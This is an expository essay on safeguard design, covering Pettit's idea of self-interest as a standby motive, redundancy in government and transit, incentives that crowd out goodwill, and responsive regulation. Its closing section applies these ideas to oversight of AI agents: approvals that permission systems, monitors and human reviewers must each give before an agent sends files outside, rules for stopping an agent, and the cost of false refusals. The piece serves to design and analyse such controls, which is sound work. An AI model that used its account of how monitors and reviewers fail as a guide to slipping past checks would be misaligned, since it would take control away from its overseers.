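Critics of functional explanation often preferred rational-choice theory, which uses economic models to explain behaviour outside the market. Its mechanism is people mainly pursuing their own advantage. Pettit, once one of these critics, argues that this mechanism also seems to be missing from much of social life. People ask for favours in the name of friendship, fair play or a past promise, and telling a friend that a favour would be to their own advantage could be an insult. Although some people use moral language to hide selfish motives, Pettit thinks it would be miraculous if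 this language gave people such reliable expectations of one another while they systematically failed to live up to it.

The economist Gary Becker suggested that people need not be conscious that they are trying to get the most of what they want. Pettit finds unconscious selfishness implausible as a general solution. Everyone deceives themselves occasionally, but unconscious selfishness on that scale would make self-deception the normal human condition.

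### Alarm bells

Pettit proposes instead that self-interest is usually inactive, like the posts that would correct the rolling ball only if it strayed. On an ordinary day people do what their culture expects of a friend, a voter or a neighbour, without working out what they will gain. But when a decision is likely to leave them much worse off, "alarm bells" ring and they weigh their own gains and losses. They then generally do what serves them better, though some people will still sacrifice their own interests.

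The alarm can go off when a situation is unfamiliar or resembles one in which the person did badly. It can also go off when they notice that others in their position are doing better, or when their own behaviour has drifted while the situation stayed the same.

Noticing the harm from a lapsed habit matters as much as having a motive to restore it, just as an aircraft's reserve circuit needs a working switch to connect it. Suppose 1,000 shopkeepers are polite to customers out of habit, and 100 of them lose the habit in a year and lose customers as a result. If 80% of the 100 notice the lost trade and 90% of those who notice correct their behavior, 72 become polite again. If only 20% notice, 18 do, although being polite is worth as much to them as before.

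People differ in how large a loss triggers the alarm, so a custom can be much more resilient in some people than in others. Pettit points out that it can still be resilient in the population as a whole, as long as enough people have a low threshold.

He treats whether people heed these alarms as an empirical question, but he answers it mainly from tradition. For at least 2,000 years, political thinkers have agreed that few people can resist temptation. Plato illustrated the danger with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible and so able to wrong others without being punished. This tradition is some evidence that people abandon a custom when they benefit from doing so, but weaker evidence that self-interest brings them back to one, since the wearer of the ring uses it to break the rules.

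### Which form the design takes

Take the output to be "the person follows the custom". Whether self-interest supports this output depends on whether following the custom pays.

| Does habit favour the custom? | Does following it pay? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person follows it out of habit, and self-interest stays idle |
| No | Yes | The alarm rings, and self-interest brings the person back |
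| Yes | No | The person follows it until the cost sets off the alarm |
| No | No | The person gives it up |

Let H stand for "habit favours the custom", A for "the alarm rings" and P for "following the custom pays". If people always act on self-interest once the alarm rings, they follow the custom when

(H and not A) or (A and P).

When following the custom is in a person's interest, this reduces to "H or A". The design is disjunctive because habit is enough on its own, and self-interest, the standby mechanism, is enough once the alarm has rung.

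When following the custom doesn't pay, the condition reduces to "H and not A". This makes the design conjunctive, since the person follows the custom only if habit favours it and self-interest does not intervene. Pettit also describes this side of the model when he gives self-interest a "filtering or policing role" over custom.

So to explain why a custom is resilient to a disturbance, Pettit has to show both that people look after their own interests and that following the custom would still serve those interests during the disturbance.

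### Patterns that correct themselves

The rule of driving on the right meets this condition, at least when a single driver strays. The philosopher David Lewis explained such conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people benefit from doing the same as everyone else. He accepted that most people follow them out of habit, but added that conscious reasoning would at once override a habit that stopped serving a person's desires. Pettit infers that Lewis was explaining why conventions are resilient, not how they began or what keeps them going from day to day. Hindriks disagrees, because Lewis gave a central role to precedent, which explains why a convention continues.

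A driver who drifts to the left has an urgent reason to move back, but only because the other drivers are on the right. If the danger comes from meeting oncoming drivers head-on, self-interest favours whichever side more than half of the others use. Self-interest therefore protects the convention against a few stray drivers but not against a mass change. That would be a common-cause failure, since it would break the habit and also remove the reason for returning to it.

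Pettit compares his account to the explanation of a stable equilibrium, a state that tends to return after a disturbance. His example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females. Suppose a population of 40 males and 60 females produces 120 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the average male has three offspring and the average female has two. Parents who produce extra sons will therefore tend to have more grandchildren. If their young inherit the tendency to produce sons, males will become more common until the numbers are equal. Fisher's argument explains why the equal ratio would recover after a disturbance, though not how it arose.

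Golf clubs may have a similar protection. Pettit imagines that they spread only because people enjoy the game. But the clubs are also useful for business. They are easy to reach from the city and too expensive for most people, so members can get to know other well-off people over a relaxed round. If the fees rose, members would have to think about whether to stay, which would draw their attention to the contacts they had made. Fewer would leave than we would normally expect, and those who did would discover what they had lost.

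He calls this virtual selection. The business contacts may never have helped golf clubs to survive, but they would if the clubs came under pressure. Biologists use a similar idea when they call a trait adaptive, meaning that it would give its bearers an advantage under selection, even if selection has never yet favoured them because of it.

### When the resilient pattern is a bad one

The same mechanism can protect a terrible institution. Slave-holders in the American South described their duties in largely religious terms, while some historians attribute slavery to economic interest. Pettit thinks both accounts could be right. Religious ideas may have guided the slave-holders' everyday conduct, while economic interest made slavery resilient. An owner who began to have moral doubts would also have seen how much money he would lose by freeing the people he enslaved. According to Pettit, this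 helps explain why opponents of slavery caused only temporary crises before the Civil War.

Anyone who wants to end a practice backed by two mechanisms has to overcome both. Moral argument could weaken an owner's belief that slavery was right, but the owner still profited from it. Slavery was resilient to moral criticism but not to military defeat, which took the decision away from the owners.

Pettit gives a similar account of people who fail to resist an oppressive government. They may obey because, for example, they believe in its authority. If they lost that belief, each could still decide not to resist, reasoning that protest is dangerous and that one more protester would make little difference.

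His example of harsh criminal penalties involves a longer chain of events. Suppose a government reduces the penalties for some kind of crime, and crime falls overall. Sooner or later somebody will still commit an outrageous crime of that kind. The media will publicise it, the public will be angry, and politicians who want to be re-elected will have to respond. In a headline or a short television clip, the only effective response is to call for harsher penalties. The harsh penalties then return, even if the evidence shows that they do more harm than good.

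Each step has to happen for the chain to work. If the publicity, the outrage, the pressure on politicians and the call for harsher penalties each follow 90% of the time, one crime restores the old penalties with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

But the lenient regime has to survive every such crime. If three occur and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one restores the old penalties is

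1 − (1 − 0.66)³ ≈ 96%.

The percentages are only an illustration, and Pettit presents the chain as a possibility rather than a finding. Reformers could also try to break it, for example by giving an independent body the power to set penalties. Still, the example shows that a pattern can be resilient even if self-interest drives only some of the people involved, since the politicians calculate their chances of re-election but the outraged members of the public aren't calculating anything.

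### Why stratification is a hard case

Modern societies give some people much more money and privilege than others. The sociologists Davis and Moore explained this stratification by its function of attracting people to positions that society needs filled but that few would otherwise want. Pettit takes no position on whether stratification has this benefit. He asks whether the benefit, if it exists, would make stratification resilient.

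A golfer who leaves a club loses contacts but can recover them by rejoining. If a society abandoned stratification, everyone would bear the losses, and no individual could reverse them. Suppose restoring it would be worth £100 to each of a million citizens, or £100 million in all. If campaigning costs each person £500 and one more campaigner makes almost no difference, each citizen does better by leaving the campaigning to others. The whole population may therefore notice the loss without anyone acting to reverse it.

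Pettit concludes that the explanation works only if some central body, such as a government, would restore stratification after a decline. He leaves open whether a government would do so. Individual employers might restore some of it, though he doesn't discuss this. For example, a hospital that couldn't find surgeons could raise their pay on its own. That would bring back some income inequality, but not necessarily the other privileges that Davis and Moore wanted to explain.

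### Was self-interest ever idle?

Hindriks argues that in Pettit's own examples, self-interest already guides decisions in ordinary times, so it isn't on standby. Enslaved people provided cheap labour, and owners bought them on a market. Golfers often compare fees before they choose a club.

This objection is more convincing for slavery than for golf. It's hard to believe that people paid for slaves without thinking about profit. But comparing fees shows only that golfers care about money. The reserve in the golf example is the value of business contacts, and a golfer looking for a cheap round may not be thinking about contacts.

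Hindriks also objects that Pettit lets only one motive explain any given action, either custom or self-interest. The man tempted to cheat may need both his conscience and his fear of disapproval to hold him back. The balance between motives can also change. Hindriks cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who argues that people typically obey a new norm because of sanctions and only later come to see it as legitimate, after which sanctions hardly matter.

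People also don't always notice when self-interest influences them. Hindriks points to psychological research on fast, automatic decisions, which people make with little awareness but which usually serve their own interests. If he is right, the polite language that Pettit relies on is poor evidence that self-interest is inactive, because people can talk sincerely about friendship while their own advantage affects what they do.

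Pettit can partly answer this, because he never claims that self-interest is always idle. He treats that as an unlikely worst case for rational-choice theory, and aims to show that self-interest could explain something even then. If self-interest is active, the black box isn't empty and the theory is in less trouble than he assumed.

But this still doesn't show that self-interest is a reserve. To show that the design is disjunctive, Pettit needs evidence that each motive would be enough by itself.

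### Motives that add up

In Hindriks's theory, a social norm exists when many people expect others to believe that everyone ought to follow a rule. The norm becomes part of an institution when it makes people more inclined to follow the rule, even if they don't always do so. For example, drivers may routinely break a speed limit but would drive even faster without one. Several motives can combine to strengthen this inclination, including belief in the rule, other people's expectations, sanctions and separate personal interests.

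Hindriks calls an institution weak if its norm motivates many people, but not strongly enough to make them comply. It is effective if people generally comply, and strong if nearly everyone has more than enough motivation to do so. One of his examples is the rule that guests should bring a bottle of wine to a dinner party. Suppose this takes 10 units of trouble and expense. The table adds up two motives, using invented figures.

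| Respect for the rule | Wish to avoid disapproval | Total | Does the guest bring wine? | What if either motive disappears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 9 | No | Still no |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | Yes | The guest stops |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | Yes | The guest stops |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | Yes | The guest continues |

If most guests were like the one in the first row, the institution would be weak. If most were like the one in the second row, it would be effective but fragile, because the practice would end if the bottle cost slightly more.

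Guests with the motives in either of the last two rows would make the institution strong, but in different ways. A guest with two motives of 9 would still bring wine if the cost rose to 17, yet would stop if either motive disappeared. For that guest the design is conjunctive. Only the guest with motives of 12 and 11 has a disjunctive design, in which each motive backs up the other. A large surplus of motivation therefore doesn't prove that a flanking mechanism exists. (The sum also assumes that the motives don't affect each other, whereas sanctions can sometimes weaken a good motive.)

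The golf club may work by addition too. Suppose a member values the game at £2,500 a year and the contacts at £1,500. At a fee of £2,000, the game alone is enough reason to stay. If the fee rises to £3,000, neither would be enough alone, but together they are worth £4,000. As Pettit supposes, the contacts played no part in keeping the member before the increase. After it, they add to the member's enjoyment of the game instead of replacing it.

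Hindriks also concludes that Pettit was wrong to give persistence and resilience separate explanations. If respect for a rule gives people more motivation than they need, it explains both why they follow the rule now and why they would still follow it if they had more to lose by doing so. This is a good reason not to assume that the explanations must differ, though they can, as they do for the rolling ball.

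### Can the theory explain fragility?

The posts, the heating system and the co-pilot all illustrate how something returns to its course. Hindriks asks how a theory built on these examples can explain why people break norms. He notes that Pettit allows for self-interest to disrupt a custom when it becomes too burdensome, but finds this surprising because Pettit's theory also uses self-interest to explain why customs hold.

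The two effects are compatible because, once people notice whether following a custom benefits them, self-interest restores the custom if it does and undermines it if it doesn't. Pettit's model can therefore explain some fragile customs, although he says little about when to expect them. He does warn against assuming that every custom without a self-interested reserve is fragile. Its moral justification might also act as a reserve, though he expects self-interest to be stronger when the two conflict.

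Hindriks thinks his theory also accounts better for differences between people. He describes saints, who always follow norms; villains, who follow them only to avoid serious punishment; and sinners, who feel the force of a norm but sometimes give in to temptation. Pettit's model can accommodate saints and villains better than Hindriks allows, because its thresholds vary and it leaves room for self-sacrifice. Sinners are harder to accommodate because they feel the pull of the norm and of their own interests at the same time, while in Pettit's model one motive recedes when the other takes over.

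The model's larger aim is to reconcile the self-interested person of economics with the way people ordinarily understand themselves. Tieffenbach (2016), in *The virtual reality of the invisible hand*, examines whether it does so in connection with invisible-hand explanations, which trace a social outcome to the actions of many people who didn't intend it. She divides these explanations into normative, historical and theoretical ones, and finds the idea of virtual self-interest helpful for understanding all three, but doubts that it reconciles economics with common sense.

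Hindriks credits Tieffenbach with the point that common sense already recognises self-interest as a reason people break with custom. If so, Pettit draws too sharp a contrast between the two pictures of human motives. Pettit's own evidence for the alarm bells supports Tieffenbach's point, since he appeals to the common wisdom that few people resist temptation.

According to *Rationality and Self-Interest in Pettit's Model of Virtual Reality*, a dissertation on the 1995 essay "The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus", the essay has drawn few critiques, and most of them focus on its explanation of resilience.

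### Testing a motive that has never acted

People's behaviour gives no direct evidence of a motive that has never affected it. Pettit suggests that such motives are probably rare. If self-interest would protect a custom today, it may well have done so in earlier crises, which would help explain why the custom survived. Historians could look for cases where this happened. Without such cases, his suggestion is only a conjecture, and it cannot be tested this way for a custom that has never come under pressure.

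Such explanations also risk explaining too much, because it is easy to think of a benefit for almost any custom that has lasted. A useful explanation has to specify the disturbance, the benefit and the people who would notice losing that benefit. It should also be possible to prove it wrong. If members left their golf clubs after a modest rise in fees, while knowing that the business contacts were as valuable as ever, that would count against Pettit's explanation.

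A fee increase could provide a fairly good test. Suppose a golf club has 200 members who do business there and 200 who don't. After the increase, 10 members of the first group (5%) and 50 of the second (25%) leave. If the groups have similar incomes and are equally keen on golf, the difference suggests that business contacts make membership more resilient. Knowing only that most members stayed would be much weaker evidence, since they might have stayed just because they love golf.

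This result still wouldn't show that the contacts had been idle before the increase, because Hindriks could reply that they had been keeping some members in the club all along. Retirement would help separate the two possibilities, because it makes business contacts much less valuable but golf no less enjoyable. If the contacts had been idle, members who retired while the fee was low would leave in larger numbers only when it rose. If some members had needed the contacts all along, more of them would leave on retiring, even at the old fee. Retirement also changes people's income and free time, so the right comparison would be with retired members who had never used the club for business.

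Researchers could apply the same reasoning to many customs at once. Pettit pictures people constantly inventing fashions, dances, ceremonies and ways of using technology, most of which disappear. He expects those that serve people's interests or some social function to last. If he is right, beneficial customs should survive disturbances more often than equally old and popular customs that bring no benefit. The researchers would have to judge which customs are beneficial before they knew which had survived, or they would be tempted to find a benefit in every custom that survived.

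A backup motive can disappear without anyone noticing, just as an aircraft's reserve circuit can fail unnoticed while it is idle. Business people might begin to meet their clients elsewhere, while golfers kept renewing their membership because they enjoyed the game. The club would look as secure as ever until the next fee increase. So a fee increase that members accepted 20 years ago is weak evidence of how they would react to one now.

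## Institutions and motives: when a second safeguard helps or harms the first

Governments plan their safeguards, unlike the business contacts that may keep golfers in their club, and can choose whether to make them conjunctive or disjunctive. But people react to safeguards in ways that locks and wires don't. An official may take less care after learning that someone else will check the work, whereas adding a reserve circuit doesn't make the main circuit work any worse.

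### Elections and "auxiliary precautions"

*Federalist No. 51* is one of the essays written in 1787 and 1788 to urge Americans to ratify their constitution. Its author, usually identified as James Madison, called dependence on the people the "primary control" on government, but thought experience had also shown the need for "auxiliary precautions".

Elections alone are a fragile safeguard. They come at intervals, voters see little of what officials do, and a majority may approve of a government that mistreats a minority. Madison wanted officeholders to restrain one another as well. He wanted to tie each person's interests to the powers of the office, so that an ambitious senator would defend the Senate against an ambitious president even if he lacked public spirit. Self-interest backs up public spirit here much as it backs up habit in Pettit's account, except that here the arrangement is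 deliberate.

The American system uses both forms of design.

| Output | What it takes | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A bill becomes law with the president's approval | The House passes it, the Senate passes it and the president signs it | Conjunctive |
| A corrupt mayor faces charges | A state or a federal prosecutor brings a case | Disjunctive |
| A president seeking re-election loses office | The voters choose someone else, or the House impeaches and the Senate convicts | Disjunctive, with a conjunctive part |

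Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch of a republic, so he worried most that it would act wrongly, such as by passing an oppressive law. Requiring two chambers to agree makes such laws less likely but also blocks some good ones. The president's veto adds a third condition, although two-thirds of each chamber can override it.

A disjunctive design, in which either institution can act alone, makes more sense for exposing wrongdoing. If the state prosecutor is a friend of the mayor, a federal prosecutor can still act. Removing an elected president is more serious, and a mistaken removal would cancel the voters' decision, so impeachment requires both chambers to act.

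Madison also saw that two chambers add little if they are alike. He recommended electing them in different ways and connecting them as little as their common work allowed. Until 1913 state legislatures chose senators, while voters elected the House directly. Political parties have since connected the chambers in a way he did not plan for. The legal scholars Levinson and Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that members of Congress now compete mainly as Democrats and Republicans, rather than as defenders of their institution. When one party controls both chambers and the presidency, loyalty to it can weaken all three checks at once.

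### Landau's case for duplication

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau challenged administrative reformers, who have often treated two agencies with the same job as a waste of money. He began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, but the pilot later said he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau thought government could become reliable in the same way.

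He relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system with enough redundancy can be more reliable than any of its parts. As with independent brake circuits, the failure rates multiply. If each agency fails at a task 20% of the time, adding one more requires another budget but divides the chance that they all fail by five.

In a government with no overlap, one failed step can make a whole process fail. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on Landau's paper, points out that a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Giving every step an independent, equally reliable spare would raise that to 99%.

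Landau's second argument concerns learning. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he calls every new plan an experiment and recommends running several competing strategies separately. An organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with. The blog's example is American military satellite launches. The Defense Department had been paying an average of more than $400 million per launch before SpaceX showed that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost less than $100 million. Those launches may not all have been comparable, but without a second supplier the department would have found it much harder to tell that it was paying too much.

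The arithmetic holds only if the agencies fail for different reasons, each works as hard as it would alone, and one success is enough. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, use the last condition to distinguish the meanings of duplication in the armed forces. They ask whether a commander needs only the best result from several units or can use all their results, and whether the units are alike.

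| | Only the best result is needed | All the results are useful |
|---|---|---|
| Identical units | Parallel communication lines | More armoured divisions |
| Different units | Bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, each able to devastate the Soviet Union | Fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns defending the same cities |

The left-hand column lists flanking mechanisms in the plainest sense. The right-hand column lists mostly extra capacity, though any part not needed today could serve as a reserve.

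Organizations can also duplicate systems for reasons unrelated to reliability. Blanken and Lepore describe two medium-range missiles of the 1950s, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter, which one general thought "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". They attribute the duplication to each service's wish to expand. The missiles might still have backed each other up, but they would probably have shared more weaknesses than two less similar ones.

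### Buses, trains and bridges

Jonathan Bendor, who gave the earlier example of the two brake circuits, looked for evidence in public transport. His report *Redundancy in Public Transit*, an earlier version of his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*, compares three American regions.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, one agency ran buses and another ran the BART rail system, and their territories partly overlapped. Two long strikes hit the buses, while mechanical trouble and labour disputes hit the trains. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, a failure in one didn't impair the other, and the two together were more reliable than either alone.

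Washington had a single agency for the railway and the buses. Its system proved more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because of a conservative technical design. But managers concentrated on finishing the railway and neglected the ageing buses for several years. Cutting bus routes that ran parallel to the railway saved several million dollars a year, though Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money.

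In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two regional agencies duplicated transit planning by promoting rival designs, which gave the state legislature a real choice and time to consider it. At the start, nobody had envisaged the design that emerged. But the rivalry also became too personal, and Bendor suggested formal rules for such contests.

Three regions are too few to establish a general law, and Washington shows that a well-built single system can perform well without a rival. The Bay Area supports Landau most strongly because it met his conditions. Its agencies had separate labour disputes, and a commuter needed only one way to get to work.

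That commuter also needed the backup to have room. After the 1989 earthquake closed the Bay Bridge, many people switched to BART's tunnel under the bay, which had what ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy* describes as "huge and underused capacity". Others drove across different bridges. In 2013 a strike stopped BART, and its passengers needed the roads. By then demand on the Bay Bridge already exceeded its capacity, according to *What the BART Strike Means for the Regional Transit Agenda* (2013) by SPUR, a Bay Area planning organisation. A few more cars can turn congestion on a nearly full road into gridlock.

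A region can therefore lose its spare capacity without closing any routes. As the population grows, people fill the spare room on every route, so each one looks more efficient but becomes less useful as a backup for the others.

### Leaving the work to someone else

An agency with a rival may compete harder, or it may relax because the other will probably do the job. Landau's arithmetic includes neither effect. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) models the relaxing with a team whose members each look for the same error. If everyone misses it, the system fails and every member receives the same punishment.

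Take two checkers. Let e be the probability that there is an error, m₁ and m₂ the probabilities that each checker misses it, B the punishment and c(m₁) the cost of the first checker's effort. The first checker chooses m₁ to minimise

e × m₁ × m₂ × B + c(m₁).

If the second checker misses 10% of errors, the first checker's extra care avoids only a tenth as much punishment as it would if they worked alone. Both therefore take less care than a lone checker would. In Cheng's model this always happens, and each new member makes the others less careful.

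Whether the whole team becomes less reliable depends on the cost of care. Under Cheng's condition, adding checkers helps only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of care, with respect to the chance of missing an error, is greater than 1, so that each successive halving of a checker's miss rate costs more than the last. The table applies the model to three cases, with the punishment set so that a lone checker misses 1% of errors.

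| Cost of each further halving of the miss rate | One checker misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the last | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Same as the last | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 30% less than the last | 1% | 4.9% | 6.7% |

In the middle row, two checkers each miss 10% of errors and three each miss about 22%. They have divided the original effort among themselves, so the extra salaries don't reduce the number of errors that all of them miss. The last row might describe a long legal file, where a reader works for hours before finding anything and then finds each further error more easily. Even in the first row, the benefit is far smaller than it would be if the checkers worked independently and each kept up the original effort, since two checkers who each missed 1% would both miss only 0.01%.

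The result depends on the shared punishment. If an employer held each checker responsible for every error they missed, including those a colleague caught, checkers could no longer relax because someone else was also checking. The employer would need a record of what each checker approved before seeing the other's decision.

Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* applies the same reasoning to the separation of powers. Its author, a former head of a university department, had seen documents pass through a series of reviewers and still contain glaring errors because everyone assumed that someone else had read them carefully. Two chambers, a president and the courts may likewise rely on one another and produce a worse law than a single chamber with full responsibility would, though he thinks this happens only some of the time. He also suggests that American judges defer to legislatures on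 ordinary economic laws partly because stricter review would encourage careless lawmaking. He quotes Madison's admission in *Federalist No. 62* that the complicated check on legislation might sometimes be "injurious as well as beneficial".

Cheng's checkers all want to avoid the same failure. Government agencies may have aims of their own, and Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, builds this into a game in which a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Ting reaches several results:

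- Extra agencies can help a leader whose aims differ from theirs.
- They help less if even one agency already wants roughly what the leader wants.
- Several agencies can achieve less than one if each leaves the work to the others.
- The leader may not need a second agency if it's possible to take the task away from the first.

Landau and Ting consider different causes of failure, so Ting's conclusion isn't simply the reverse of Landau's. Landau's agencies fail by accident, and a spare agency protects against accidents. In Ting's model, an agency may fail because it would rather do something else, and a second agency gives the leader an alternative. The threat of losing the task can have the same effect at lower cost, as a standby mechanism, if the agency believes the threat.

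American competition law shows why a legislature might want the alternative. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission and authorized it to enforce the Clayton Act, a law against anticompetitive practices, alongside the Justice Department and private plaintiffs. According to the Cato Institute's *Two's a Crowd*, Congress feared that the department's enforcement through the courts would be inadequate. The design is disjunctive if the output is "someone brings a case against the firm". On Ting's reasoning, it is most useful when the department is unwilling to act and least useful when the department already shares Congress's aims.

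A firm with two enforcers, however, has to satisfy both. Officials who answer to several bodies have a similar problem. The political scientist Herman Finer, whose 1940s debate with Carl Friedrich opens *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, held that democratic government rests on clear lines of command. His objection is strongest where the bodies can give conflicting orders and weaker where they can only investigate and publish.

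### The day-care fine

Cheng's checkers put in less effort because they gain less from it, but their motives stay the same. A second safeguard can also change the motive the first depends on.

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children after closing time and a teacher had to wait with them. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes the experiment. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, whenever a parent was at least ten minutes late. The other four made no change.

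Lateness in the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. At the start of the seventeenth week the centres dropped the fine. Parents kept arriving late at the higher rate until the study ended four weeks later. There was no comparable change in the four centres without a fine.

If the output is "the parent arrives on time", the fine was supposed to make the design disjunctive, with money bringing in the parents whom consideration for the teacher did not. It seems to have damaged the first mechanism instead. Suppose a parent's guilt about being late weighs as much as a charge of g shekels. A fine of f shekels reduces the guilt by d. The total deterrent changes from g to

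g − d + f,

so the fine reduces lateness only if f is greater than d. If guilt was worth 20 shekels and the fine removed 15 of them, the parent would face a deterrent of 5 + 10 = 15, and would be late more often than before. Removing the fine would leave only 5.

The formula predicts a further rise in lateness when the fine ended, but Gneezy and Rustichini saw no clear rise. The 10-shekel fine may have been deterring hardly anyone, or some of the guilt may have returned.

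"A Fine Is a Price" offers two explanations. The fine may have changed the meaning of lateness from imposing on a teacher to buying an extra service, and parents continued to see it that way after the centre dropped the fine. Or the fine may have given parents information. Before it, they didn't know how the centre would respond to repeated lateness and might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. In the second explanation, the fine reduced parents' fear and need not have changed their conscience. The results don't show which explanation is right.

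It also can't show what a large fine would have done. At 100 shekels, most parents would probably have been punctual whatever they felt about the teacher. But punctuality would then have depended on the fine alone, and could have collapsed if the centre stopped collecting it.

Ten centres in one city are a small sample, but Holmås and colleagues (2010) found a similar pattern in Norway, in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* Hospitals there sometimes had to keep patients who were ready to leave, because the local authority had no care place for them. Stays were longer where hospitals fined the authorities for the delay. Columbia Business School's *How Incentives Can Hurt Group Productivity and Shared Resources* reports related research, which found that incentives can let free riders exploit groups that rely on informal norms.

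Economists call this effect crowding out, and it is far from universal. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives sometimes weakened people's concern for others and sometimes strengthened it. They think much depends on how people interpret the incentive, for instance whether they see it as a sign of distrust.

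### When sanctions strengthen cooperation

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens to keep or put in a common pot. Each token in the pot earned 0.4 for every member, or 1.6 in total, so each person did best by contributing nothing even though the group did best if everyone contributed. Contributions fell towards zero over ten rounds.

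In another version, members could see what the others had given and pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions rose, and they came close to the maximum in groups that stayed together. Many people seem willing to contribute as long as others do, but without sanctions a few free riders gradually discourage the rest. Sanctioning the free riders keeps everyone else willing to contribute, so here the second mechanism supports the first.

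This too depends on who punishes whom. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. In some, including Athens and Muscat, participants often punished people who had contributed generously, and the power to punish raised cooperation much less.

Charges outside the laboratory can also work well. In 2002 Ireland introduced a levy of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by about 90%. Few shoppers had felt guilty about taking a free bag, so the levy had little to crowd out, and d in the formula was close to zero. A publicity campaign had also explained the levy's purpose before it began, which may have led people to see it as a statement about litter rather than a price.

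### Beginning with people who comply willingly

Madison designed institutions for people who were not angels, and David Hume went further, endorsing the maxim that a constitution should treat every man as a knave. Pettit argues against this maxim in *Republicanism* (1997). If most people already behave well for good reasons, rules made for knaves may insult them, teach them to think about what they can get away with, and so produce the behaviour the rules were meant to prevent.

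His alternative starts with the people who comply willingly. Before threatening anyone, institutions should screen, which means choosing suitable people for a position and changing the options open to them. Where sanctions are necessary, they should support the reasons people already have for complying. Public esteem can do this, because an official who behaves well out of conviction is also glad to have a good name. Severe penalties remain available for those who still don't comply but, as in virtual control, are not used on anyone else.

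Ayres and Braithwaite had given regulators a practical version in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their pyramid has persuasion at the broad base, then a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty and finally the loss of the firm's licence. An inspector starts at the bottom and moves up only when a firm refuses to cooperate.

A rough calculation suggests that Pettit's approach is better than threatening everyone when goodwill is common. Suppose 900 of 1,000 firms comply willingly and the other 100 look for ways to cheat. If a harsh regime causes 1% of the willing firms to stop complying, it loses 9 firms and has to make 9% of the cheats comply to offset the loss. If only half the firms were willing, making 1% of the cheats comply would be enough. Regulators would therefore need some idea of how common goodwill is before adopting Pettit's approach.

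Field evidence supports parts of the scheme. In Makkai and Braithwaite's study of Australian nursing home inspections in the early 1990s, compliance improved where inspectors expressed disapproval but treated managers with respect, and worsened where inspectors stigmatised them. The comparison was observational, so the homes may also have differed in other ways. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations, and found that the lasting ones usually punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily. A light penalty reminds an otherwise cooperative farmer of the rule and assures the neighbours that someone is watching.

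Neither body of work tests Pettit's whole scheme against a uniform penalty. The day-care experiment gives more support to his claim that sanctions can damage goodwill than to his proposed remedy. The cooperation experiments also suggest that being too patient is risky, since willing contributors may give up if they see others cheat for long without consequence.

Escalation also has two practical requirements. First, the heaviest penalties must still work when an inspector needs them. A regulator that has not revoked a licence for 20 years may no longer have the staff or the political support to do it. Second, there must be a later opportunity to escalate. A factory inspector can begin with a warning about a blocked fire exit, because the factory probably won't burn down in the next week. A first offence by someone who could launch a missile might leave no chance to escalate, so the safeguards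 have to come beforehand, through careful selection and a second key.

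## Oversight of powerful AI systems

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, for example by writing programs and running them on a company's computers. It can act much faster than a person can review its work, so its owners have to decide beforehand how to combine its safeguards.

### Approving an action and stopping it

Suppose an agent is about to send files to an outside server, and a permission system, an automated monitor and a human reviewer must each allow the transfer. The design is conjunctive for the output "the files leave" and disjunctive for the output "the agent stops", because any one of the three can stop it. The car's two locks can also be described in both ways.

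A company could spoil the design by requiring both its monitor and its safety team to agree before anyone halts an agent. The agent would then keep running if either of them missed the problem.

Requiring all three reviewers to approve an agent's transfer is safer than letting any one of them block it by objecting. The two rules give the same result when every reviewer responds. But if one is asleep, the first rule blocks the transfer, while the second allows it unless another reviewer objects.

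The price is needless stops. If each check wrongly refuses 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, three checks together refuse about 3%. That may seem tolerable, but an agent can take a hundred actions to finish one task. The chance of finishing a harmless task without interruption is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

with one check and

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

with three. To raise the second figure to 95%, each check could wrongly refuse only about one harmless action in 6,000.

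Developers can reduce this drawback by requiring the full set of approvals only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending data externally. They can also let a stop command pause the work instead of cancelling it. A pause can still cause harm, though. If an agent is paused halfway through moving a hospital's records, doctors may not be able to use them until someone restarts it.

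### OpenAI's safety cases and monitors

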